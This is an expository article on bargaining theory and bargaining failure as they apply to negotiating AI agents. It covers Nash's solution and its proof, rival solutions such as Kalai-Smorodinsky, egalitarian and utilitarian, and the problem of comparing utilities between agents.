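# Bargaining theory and bargaining failure between AI agents

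## What is a bargaining problem, and what counts as failure?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties divide the benefits of a deal. Each party would rather have some deal than none, but they rank the possible deals differently. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the field its mathematical form. It describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". If there were only one way, they would have nothing to bargain over. The paper's examples are a single seller facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and an employer negotiating with a union.

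Bargainers sometimes end up with nothing, or with less than they could have had. Economists and political scientists have studied such failures for decades in strikes, lawsuits and wars. Software that negotiates could fail in the same ways.

### The range of AI agents

Here, an AI agent is any AI system that can make offers and accept deals, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Some already do this for small sums. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, running on its Claude language models, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. In one exchange, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

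*AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese-language account of a *Financial Times* story, reports that AI companies are considering larger uses, such as agents that would settle customer-service disputes or seek better pay for their users. Anthropic is weighing how often such an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other party's agent. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes an academic study in which five leading models negotiated against one another to find out which does best and why.

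The most speculative cases involve systems that do not exist yet. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies the word "bargaining" to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading to diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence. He suggests that future AIs might bargain over shares of computing power, payment for their own labour, or the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave. These agents may also meet without having been trained together. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, imagine two companies that each train a negotiator without consulting the other and then deploy it. The same few concepts describe these cases and the folding bike, though the stakes are very different.

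### Dividing a hundred dollars

Take two agents, A and B, who can divide $100 in any way they both accept. If they do not agree, both get nothing.

Dollars alone do not capture what each has at stake, because the two may differ in their attitude to risk. Economists therefore work with utility, a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, attitude to risk included. Nash borrowed the construction from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the numbers from choices among gambles. Suppose a Mr Smith can say whether he prefers a Buick for certain or a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, and can do the same for every other such pair. If his answers are consistent (they never run in a circle, for instance), there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes so that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes,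 weighted by their probabilities:

u(X with probability p, otherwise Y) = p · u(X) + (1 − p) · u(Y)

An agent "prefers" X to Y if it picks X when offered both, and it has a utility function if its picks are consistent enough. These definitions don't require the agent to have an inner life. The utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

Suppose A's utility equals the number of dollars it gets, and B's equals the square root of the number it gets. Each is offered a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. A's expected utility from the toss is 50, so A would trade it for $50 in cash but no less. B's utility from $100 is 10, so its expected utility from the toss is 5, the same as its utility from a certain $25. B is risk-averse because it would accept as little as $25 for a toss that pays $50 on average. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation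 and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the same two utility functions in a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, where the candidate is the risk-averse party.

Each split of the money gives a pair of utilities:

| Dollars to A | Dollars to B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 8 |
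| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, these points lie on the curve u_B = √(100 − u_A). The curve bows outward because each additional dollar adds less to B's utility than the one before. The first $25 raises B's utility from 0 to 5, while the last $25 raises it only from 8.66 to 10.

The curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available change would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some agreement could produce. Here that means the curve and everything beneath it down to zero, since the agents could also agree to throw money away or leave the matter to chance. Both Nash and Kıbrıs assume that agents can agree to a lottery, as a couple might toss a coin between the park and the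 cinema. This makes the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. A lottery can still be worse for both agents than a plain split. Tossing a coin for the whole $100 gives A and B expected utilities of 50 and 5, while giving $70 to A and $30 to B yields 70 and 5.48.

The point (0, 0), where both get nothing, is the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that a deal needs everyone's consent, but any one party can cause disagreement alone. So no party has to accept terms worse than its disagreement payoff. The worst terms a party would accept are its reservation value. For A and B that is zero dollars, since any positive sum beats nothing. In a sale, the reservation value is a price. Suppose the buyer of the folding bike would have paid up to $100 and the seller would have refused anything under $40 (both figures are invented). Every price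 in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the surplus, the amount they gain together by trading, is $60. At a price of $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $35.

Every division of the full $100 lies on the frontier, including the one that gives A everything, so efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine how the money is split. Nash chose the point that maximizes the product of the two gains, and other theorists have defended other points.

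The agents' own incentives do not settle the matter either, because a bargaining problem can have many equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent would gain by deviating alone. Suppose A and B each write down a demand without seeing the other's, and get what they asked for only if the demands add up to $100 or less. If A writes $60 and B writes $40, neither can gain by changing its own demand, because a higher demand would leave both with nothing and a lower one would get that agent less money. The same is true of $30 and $70, and of every other pair that adds up to $100. It is also true when both demand the full $100, since both get nothing and neither can get more by changing only its own demand.

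### Why this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

Discussions of cooperation often start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which poses a different problem from bargaining. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each. Each would most like to be the lone defector, but neither can expect the other to agree to that. Mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement, and they lack only a way to hold each other to it, which a binding contract would provide.

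Being able to sign a binding contract does not help A and B agree on a split. They could bind themselves to 60/40 or to 40/60, and they would still have to choose between the two.

Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem roughly as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. A simple example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. If each instead got 1 whenever they attended the same concert, they might still fail to meet, but they would have no conflict over which concert to choose. Stastny and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on cooperation among learning agents had concentrated on games like the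 Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome. An agent that has learned to cooperate in those games has had no practice in choosing among several such outcomes.

Actual disputes tend to involve both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues this against scholars who sorted international issues into one type or the other. An arms or trade treaty can always be written in many ways, so states must first bargain over which version to adopt. Then they must enforce it, and at that stage the temptation to cheat makes their situation resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes a treaty easier to enforce. But favourable terms are also worth more, which gives each side a reason to hold out for them. If this carries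 over to AI agents, better tools for binding one another to agreements would make enforcement easier but might make bargaining harder.

### Four forms of failure

Bargaining failure is any result that all parties like less than some agreement that was available to them. It takes four main forms:

- Impasse, where bargaining ends without a deal. In an example of DiGiovanni's, one agent holds to a demand for 50% of a resource and the other to 70%. With $100 on the table, both would leave empty-handed.
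- Costly delay. Two states hold out for better terms in an arms treaty, and in the meantime both pay for weapons that the treaty would have made unnecessary.
- A wasteful deal. In a barter example of Nash's, Bill and Jack could trade a book for a knife, for gains of 4 and 2. If Bill also gave up his whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen and toy, the gains would be 12 and 5.
- Open conflict. Two countries fight a war and finish with a border they could have drawn beforehand, without the dead.

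Some disappointing results are not bargaining failures. If a seller will not go below $80 and the buyer will not go above $60, no deal would benefit both, and they are right to walk away. A split of $99 to $1 may be unfair, but it is not a failure in this sense either, because no other split is better for both.

Bargaining failure is hard to spot from outside. In Anthropic's market, the employees' agents had more than 500 items on offer and made 186 deals. Some of the unsold items may have been missed opportunities, and others may have had no buyer willing to pay a price the owner would accept. Telling them apart requires knowing both sides' reservation values.

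### The puzzle

By definition, a failure leaves all parties worse off than some deal they could have made. Why would rational agents let that happen?

Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences, and took it as reasonable that they would agree to the solution his theory identifies. But real negotiations proceed through offers and counteroffers, and each party is often unsure of the least the other would accept, as Fearon pointed out in his article on international cooperation.

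War is the hardest case. Some leaders are irrational, and some enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, sets both explanations aside and asks why rational leaders who count the full cost to their states would still fight. He argues that fighting is costly even when the prize is worth it, so both sides would do better to reach the same final settlement without fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show why they did not find that settlement in advance. Fearon thinks the common answer, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, fails to do this.

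His argument depends on the difference between judging a choice ex ante, by what the agent knew when it chose, and ex post, by how things turned out. Conflict is always wasteful ex post, but that doesn't mean anyone chose badly ex ante. Suppose A is certain that B would accept an even split, and thinks there is a 90% chance that B would accept $30. If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for $70, it will get 0.9 × $70 = $63 on average, compared with $50 from offering an even split, so the demand is a good bet. But if B's principal has told it to refuse anything under $40, both get nothing, even though B would have accepted an even split.

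A conversation beforehand may not prevent this, because B would gain from telling A that it will turn down $30 even if that were false. Private information of this kind, which its owner has reason to misstate, is one of the two explanations that Fearon found convincing. The other is that a party may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to the deal.

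## Why did Nash pick the split that maximises the product of gains?

Economists before Nash generally thought that a bargaining problem had no definite answer, because the split would depend on how well each side haggled. Nash set out to find one. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he did so as an undergraduate, in a paper for an elective course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed.

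Nash left out the haggling and listed a few properties, or axioms, that an agreement between equally skilled, rational bargainers should have. He proved that only one rule satisfies them all. A rule that assigns one agreement to every bargaining problem is called a bargaining solution. In symbols, f(S, d) is the pair of utilities that the solution assigns, where S is the feasible set and d = (d_A, d_B) is the disagreement point.

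### The four axioms

- Pareto efficiency. If s and t are both feasible and t gives both agents more than s, then f(S, d) ≠ s. This rules out deals that throw money away. It also rules out impasse whenever some deal would benefit both.
- Symmetry. If d_A = d_B, and (y, x) is feasible whenever (x, y) is, then f(S, d) gives both agents the same utility. This rules out favouring an agent for its name or its role. Nash described the axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill.
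- Independence of the scale of utility. If α·u_A + β replaces u_A, with α > 0, then A's utility at the solution changes by the same formula and the dollars stay put. The same goes for B. This rules out maximizing the sum of the two utilities, for example, because doubling B's numbers could then move money to B although B's choices were the same as before.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If S lies inside a larger set T, and f(T, d) is in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d). Suppose two agents would settle on $60 and $40 if they could choose any split. If a law then forbids the first to take more than $80, they should still settle on $60 and $40.

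Nash defended the last axiom by arguing that if two agents regard a certain bargain as fair, they should be willing to agree first to consider only a smaller set of bargains that contains it. He built the scale axiom into his account of utility rather than listing it separately.

Only one solution satisfies all four. Among the feasible points that leave neither agent worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest value of

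(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution. It satisfies the scale axiom because multiplying all of B's utilities by 9 multiplies every product by 9, so the same split still has the largest product.

Suppose two agents are dividing $100. A's utility is the number of dollars it gets, x, and B's is the square root of the number it gets, 100 − x. Both get zero if they disagree, so the product of their gains is x · √(100 − x). This product is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when 2(100 − x) = x, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33.

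| Dollars to A | Dollars to B | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 353.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 379.5 |
| 66.67 | 33.33 | 384.9 |
| 75 | 25 | 375.0 |

B gets the smaller share because it is more risk-averse than A. If B valued money the way A does, they would split it evenly.

### The proof

The proof turns a lopsided problem into a symmetric one. The first step is to measure A's utility in units of 66.67 and B's in units of 5.77, which the scale axiom permits. The disagreement point stays at (0, 0), and the split with the largest product moves to (1, 1). If a and b are the new utilities, the frontier is b = √(3 − 2a).

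Next, draw the straight line a + b = 2, which passes through (1, 1). The whole feasible set lies on or below it. To see why, suppose some feasible point (p, q) had p + q > 2. Because the set is convex, every point on the segment from (1, 1) to (p, q) would be feasible too. Moving a small fraction ε of the way along it leads to a point whose product is

1 + ε(p + q − 2) + ε²(p − 1)(q − 1)

When ε is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product is greater than 1. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such point exists.

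Suppose a different problem has a rectangular feasible set T, centred on the diagonal a = b, with one side along the line a + b = 2. T is large enough to contain the actual feasible set. In T, symmetry requires equal utilities and efficiency requires a point on the line, so the solution must be (1, 1). Because the actual feasible set lies inside T and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1) its solution too. Converting back to the original units gives $66.67 and $33.33.

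### What the efficiency axiom assumes

Efficiency matters most of the four axioms for the study of bargaining failure, because it rules out failure by assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and Markets*, note that under this axiom the parties never end in disagreement. If bargaining itself uses up resources, they must also agree at once. The usual defence is that two agents who had settled on a wasteful deal could reopen it and both do better, but this assumes that the renegotiation would succeed.

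Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the efficiency axiom can be replaced by the assumption that both agents always gain something compared with disagreement. Together with the other three axioms, this assumption implies efficiency. For example, suppose two agents both value money as A does, and a rule gives them $25 each out of $100 and wastes the rest. If we halve both utility scales, the scale axiom requires utilities of 12.5 each. But the halved feasible set lies inside the original one and still contains (25, 25), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires utilities of 25 each, and the rule can't satisfy both axioms. Roth's result still doesn't allow for impasse, because agents who fail to agree gain nothing, which violates his assumption too.

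### Zeuthen's route to the same point

In 1930, two decades before Nash, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described how two sides haggle. Suppose A proposes $75 for itself and B proposes an even split. Each can accept the other's proposal, or insist on its own and risk a breakdown. A gets 75 if it prevails and 50 if it gives in, so insisting is worthwhile for A as long as the chance of a breakdown is below (75 − 50)/75, or 33%. For B the limit is (7.07 − 5)/7.07, or 29%. B can bear less risk, so B concedes next. If B now offers A $60, A's limit drops to 20% while B's is 21%, so A concedes next.

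Write a for A's proposal and b for B's. A's limit is 1 − u_A(b)/u_A(a), and B's is 1 − u_B(a)/u_B(b). Rearranging shows that A's limit is the higher one exactly when

u_A(a) · u_B(a) > u_A(b) · u_B(b)

So the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always concedes, and if each concession is just large enough that the other side must concede next, the process ends at the split with the largest product. John Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in terms of utility and proved that it selects the same settlement as Nash's, as Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. As a corollary, Harsanyi concluded that a threat helps the agent that makes it only if carrying it out would increase the other side's loss from conflict by a larger proportion than its own.

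Zeuthen's rule for who concedes is only a plausible assumption. It also requires each agent to know the other's limit. An agent that expects the more cautious side to yield has a reason to exaggerate how much risk it would take.

### Unequal bargaining power

Dropping the symmetry axiom allows one agent to count for more. The weighted Nash solution maximizes

(u_A − d_A)^w · (u_B − d_B)^(1 − w)

where w, between 0 and 1, stands for A's bargaining power. In the $100 problem A then gets 200w/(1 + w) dollars. Equal weights give $66.67 again, and B needs a weight of 2/3, twice A's, to obtain an even split.

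Any efficient split that gives both agents something maximizes the weighted product for some value of w, so working out w from the deal does not explain the deal. An explanation has to get the weights from somewhere else, such as the agents' relative patience in a model of haggling.

### When the agents cannot toss a coin

The proof requires a convex feasible set, which Nash justified by letting agents agree to lotteries. Without lotteries, the axioms can contradict one another. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two concerts give the pair utilities of (3, 2) or (2, 3). Symmetry requires equal utilities, but the pair can only get them by going to different concerts, which violates efficiency. Maximizing the product doesn't settle which concert to choose, since both give a product of 6.

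A coin toss between the concerts gives each an expected 2.5, for a product of 6.25. Nash had such cases in mind when he wrote that a fair bargain might leave it to chance who gains. The loser has to abide by the toss, and here would do so because 2 is better than sitting alone at the other concert. If the prize were a single painting, the loser would get nothing and might refuse to hand it over.

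### Are the irrelevant alternatives irrelevant?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn more criticism than the other axioms. Osborne and Rubinstein argue that its plausibility depends on how the parties bargain. If they strike out unacceptable deals one by one until a single deal remains, removing some of the rejects in advance should change nothing. If they compromise between opening demands, it may change a lot. Suppose two agents each open with the most they could get and then meet halfway. Both demand $100 and they settle on $50 each. Now a law caps the first agent's share at $80. It opens at $80, the other still demands everything, and halfway is $40 and $60. The cap removed only splits that neither agent was going to end up with, and it cost the first agent $10. (A related complaint, that an agent can end up with less when the available deals improve, led to a rival solution.)

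In a 1953 paper that Kuhn and colleagues quote, Nash suggested in reply that a proposed deal competes in practice with small modifications of itself, so talks narrow to a small range and distant alternatives drop out. Later models of offers and counteroffers support this when the risk of a breakdown after each refusal is small. That supports the axiom for one style of bargaining, but the meet-in-the-middle style remains a counterexample.

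Other theorists have reached the same solution without the axiom. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (1997) replaces it with conditions on talks that cover several issues, including that the agenda should not affect the outcome. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* replaces it with a principle of justice named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. The principle rejects a pair of utilities if another available pair is better when one ignores who gets which number. If we multiply B's utility by 9, as the scale axiom allows, an even split of the $100 gives A and B utilities of 50 and 63.6, while Nash's split gives 66.7 and 52.0. The principle rejects the even split because 66.7 is more than 63.6 and 52.0 is more than 50. The weakness of this argument is that swapping numbers between A and B makes sense only if their units are comparable, and the scale axiom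 treats those units as arbitrary.

### Is utility all that matters?

Nash's solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. It makes no difference whether A and B found the $100 in the street or B earned it, or whether A had promised B half. Kıbrıs reports that critics object to this feature, which theorists call welfarism.

Part of the objection is that a product of utilities has no obvious meaning to the people bargaining. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) answers this by restating the solution in terms of actual agreements and the risk of a breakdown. Suppose the proposed deal gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, and B objects that it wants an even split. B would press the objection only if the chance of avoiding a breakdown were above 82%. A would hold out for the original deal at any chance above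 75%, so A is willing to take the risk whenever B is. At Nash's solution, each side can answer every objection by the other in this way. The restatement makes the rule easier to understand, but the rule still gives no weight to promises or to who earned the money.

Osborne and Rubinstein show why a bargaining rule needs the agents' attitudes to risk as well as their rankings of the possible splits. The splits can be relabelled in a way that preserves both agents' rankings but changes nearly every split. For instance, $50 and $50 becomes $66.67 and $33.33. A rule that used only rankings could not distinguish a split from its relabelled version, so it would have to choose a split that the relabelling leaves unchanged. There are only three: everything to A, everything to B, and nothing to either.

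### Prediction or recommendation?

Nash meant his solution as an idealized prediction. He defined a solution as the satisfaction each individual "should expect to get" from the situation, and he defended efficiency by arguing that rational people would not settle for less. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) he derived the solution again from a model of the negotiation process. Although he wrote of "fair bargains", the fairness in his axioms amounts to equal bargaining skill and does not depend on what either side needs or deserves.

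Other writers treat the rule as advice to an arbitrator, and Kıbrıs notes that the axioms then need a separate defence as standards that a society would want arbitration to meet. The coin toss between concerts is hard to defend as such a standard. An arbitrator with a consistent utility function of its own could never strictly prefer the toss to both concerts, because its expected utility from the toss is an average of its utilities from the two concerts, and an average cannot be higher than both. The arbitrator would also have to find out the agents' utilities, and B would have a reason to lie, because it would get $50 instead of $33.33 if it claimed to value money exactly as A does.

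## What do the rival solutions recommend, and can one agent's gain be compared with another's?

Under Nash's solution, an agent can end up with less because the available deals have improved. Suppose A and B each get 0 if they disagree, and the Pareto frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), with A's utility written first. By symmetry, each gets 0.75. Then new deals become possible, and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (1, 0.7) to (1, 0). For any positive gain to A, B can now get more than before. If A gets 0.75, for example, B can get up to 0.775. But Nash's solution picks the deal with the largest product of gains, which is now (1, 0.7), so B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

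In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom they objected to, with a monotonicity axiom, which leads to a different solution from Nash's.

### Gains in proportion to the best possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Let m_A and m_B be the highest utilities that A and B could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The solution is the efficient point where

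(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

In the example, both maxima are 1 before and after the change, so each agent's gain rises from 0.75 to 0.77. In the $100 problem, where A's utility is its dollars and B's is the square root of its dollars, the maxima are 100 and 10. A gets $61.80 and B gets $38.20, so each gets 61.8% of its maximum utility.

This is the only solution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the scale axiom and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity requires that an agent not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other agent's maximum stays the same. Kıbrıs proves the result by first rescaling the utilities so that both maxima are 1. The solution is then at some point (k, k), with k = 0.618 in the $100 problem. The smaller feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require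 (k, k) there. Going back to the full set adds deals without raising either maximum, so by individual monotonicity neither agent may drop below k. Since (k, k) is on the full set's frontier, neither can rise above k unless the other drops below it.

The drawback of giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives is that ruling out splits the solution did not choose can change the split it recommends. If both agents value money as A does, a law that caps the first agent's share at $80 moves the solution from an even split to $44.44 for the first agent and $55.56 for the second, although the even split is still available. Lifting the cap would therefore cost the second agent $5.56. Individual monotonicity permits that loss because lifting the cap raises the first agent's maximum.

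### Equal gains

A stronger axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that no agent end up with less when the feasible set grows. The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both agents the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. It is the only solution that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and the requirement that adding a constant to an agent's utility makes no difference.

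The egalitarian solution gives up the scale axiom, and sometimes full efficiency too. For example, if A can gain at most 1 and B can gain up to 2 whatever A gets, it gives them 1 each, even though B could gain another 1 without A losing anything.

### The largest total

The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the utilities. One argument for it is that its recommendation doesn't depend on when the agents apply it. Suppose two agents share a computer for a day, and a coin toss tonight will determine whose work is urgent. The whole day will be worth 2 to the agent with urgent work and 1 to the other, and any fraction of the day will be worth that fraction of the value. If they wait for the toss and then apply Nash's solution, each gets half the day, so each expects 0.75 beforehand. If they agree before the toss that the urgent work gets the whole day, each expects 1. The utilitarian solution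 gives the urgent work the whole day whether they apply it before or after the toss.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that an efficient rule whose results do not depend on when agreement is reached must be utilitarian, possibly with unequal weights. A weaker condition requires only that early agreement never makes anyone worse off. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions are the only ones that satisfy this condition together with efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

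Sometimes many deals have the same total. If both agents value money as A does, every split of $100 adds up to 100. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, for two agents, the rules that meet Myerson's timing condition are utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

The utilitarian solution violates the scale axiom. It fails the original monotonicity example as Nash's does, because (1, 0.7) also has the largest sum. It ignores the disagreement point, so an agent may end up worse off than if it had walked away. Theorists usually fix this by considering only deals that both sides would accept.

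### Why two of the rules need a common unit

The four solutions divide the $100 very differently:

| Solution | A's share | A's share if B's utility is multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $61.80 |
| Egalitarian | $9.51 | $61.80 |
| Utilitarian | $99.75 | $75.00 |

With the original numbers, even the whole $100 gives B a utility of only 10, so B needs $90.49 for its gain to match A's 9.51. The utilitarian solution instead gives B 25 cents and A the rest, because each further cent would add more to A's utility than to B's.

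Multiplying B's utility by 10 does not change B's choices. It also does not change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which satisfy the scale axiom, but it changes the egalitarian split by more than $50. To apply the egalitarian or utilitarian solution, someone has to decide whether a unit of A's utility counts as much as a unit of B's, which cannot be inferred from the agents' choices among gambles.

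### Ways to set the scale

The most common method gives each agent's worst option a utility of 0 and its best option a utility of 1. Multiplying B's utility by 10 has the same effect, because both agents' utilities then run from 0 to 100. On this range scale, the egalitarian solution is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution whenever disagreement is each agent's worst outcome. Maximizing total utility on a range scale is called relative utilitarianism.

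*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) traces the dispute over this method back to the 1950s. Critics point out that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but a range scale covering only a one-dollar gamble treats the dollar as equally important to both. Defenders reply that the scale is not meant to measure how much anyone enjoys anything, and that counting everyone's best option equally is simply fair. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose instead to set everyone's utility, and the value of a little extra income, equal at the poverty line. If people are risk-averse, a small transfer from someone above the line to someone below it then always raises total utility.

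Another method rescales utilities so that every agent's have the same variance across the options. An agent's scale then depends on its middling options as well as its best and worst. A third method measures a gain by how much money the agent would pay for it. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that this favours the rich, who tend to lose less utility with each dollar they pay and can outbid everyone else for the policy they prefer.

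All of these methods depend on what the agents report, and without a common scale, lying is easy. Under the egalitarian solution, B can get more money by under-reporting its utility, because it then needs more money to match the other agent's gain. Under the utilitarian solution, B benefits from over-reporting instead, and multiplying its reported utility by 100 would get it the whole $100.

Range and variance scales cancel out that kind of exaggeration but still allow another. Suppose an agent values four plans at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the last two have a real chance of winning. The gap between them is a third of the agent's range, or 0.89 standard deviations. If the agent reports 0, 0, 0 and 3 instead, the gap becomes its entire range, or 2.31 standard deviations. The lie is risky only if one of the first two plans might win. With a money scale, people may overstate what they would pay,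 and the usual remedy is to charge them when their bids change the outcome. A survey has no such check, and Pivato (2014) warns that any procedure for collecting utilities by survey seems open to manipulation.

Agents can manipulate the solutions that need no common scale too, because an agent gets more by seeming less risk-averse. Kıbrıs cites Crawford and Varian's result that when two agents divide a single good by Nash's solution, each does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function that will be accepted, whatever the other does. If both do so, they split the good equally.

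### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces the same problem of scale. The most popular approach is to choose the act with the highest expected moral value, weighting each theory by one's confidence in it. This requires a common unit, and some philosophers have proposed range or variance scales to supply it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how fragile such scales can be. Their example is a grant-maker who is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans:

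| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the first three are the only applications and both theories get equal weight. On a range scale, eradication has the highest total, 1.4, against 1 for each of the others. Adding the rat experiment widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70, which shrinks the differences between its other scaled scores. Cash then beats eradication by 1.86 to 1.83, although nobody would fund the rat experiment. The remedy is to measure the range, or the variance, only across Pareto-efficient options.

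Alternatively, one can treat the theories as bargainers and apply the weighted Nash solution, with each theory's weight equal to one's confidence in it. This needs no common unit. It also resists fanaticism better than an expected-value calculation does, though not completely. Fanaticism occurs when a theory one barely believes determines the choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. For example, about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a minute chance that they can suffer might dominate an expected-value calculation.

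But moral theories do not really negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree, and the result depends on that disagreement point. It also depends on whether decisions are taken separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is split equally between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash solution recommends a coin toss for each, which scores 0 on average under both theories. If she takes them together, it recommends letting two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both.

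Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of the expected-value approach is better. They are also unimpressed by how the Nash approach favours compromise. A donor torn between poverty and animal welfare might like to split the budget, and the Nash solution supports an even split. But if the benefits grow in proportion to the money, a coin toss for the whole budget scores just as highly, and few people who want to split the budget would accept a coin toss instead.

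### Harsanyi and the sceptics

Many economists think that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless. According to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, which disputes the view, they believe such comparisons can't be observed and that economics therefore shouldn't rank Pareto-efficient outcomes. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had doubts. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark about adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

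John Harsanyi made the best-known case on the other side, in two theorems. In the first, an impartial observer chooses between societies without knowing which member she will be. She assumes an equal chance of being each one, with that member's preferences. If she chooses rationally among such gambles, she will pick the society with the highest average utility. To do this, she must be able to judge whether she would rather be A with $60 or B with $40. Harsanyi thought that people could make such judgements by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and that everyone who did it properly would reach the same one. Critics especially doubt that everyone would agree.

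The second theorem doesn't need the observer. Suppose that each individual's preferences over gambles are consistent, that society's are too, and that society respects any preference its members all share. Then society must be maximizing a weighted sum of individual utilities. These assumptions are modest, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the utilities in the sum describe choices among gambles, and that showing they measure well-being requires a separate argument.

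Pivato takes a middle position, in which gains can be compared between people, but only roughly. If one family is healthy and safe while another is in a concentration camp, few people would deny that the first is better off, even if nobody could say by how much. Rough comparisons like this can settle questions such as whether to fund disaster relief, but they help less with ordinary bargains. If we know only that getting the full $100 matters between half as much and twice as much to B as to A, the egalitarian solution could give A anything from $39 to $83, and the utilitarian one anything from nothing to $93.75.

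Another objection is that Harsanyi's theorems take the probabilities as given, so everyone agrees on them. Economists usually prefer Leonard Savage's framework, in which each person's choices reveal that person's own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) argue that neither theorem extends well to that framework.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

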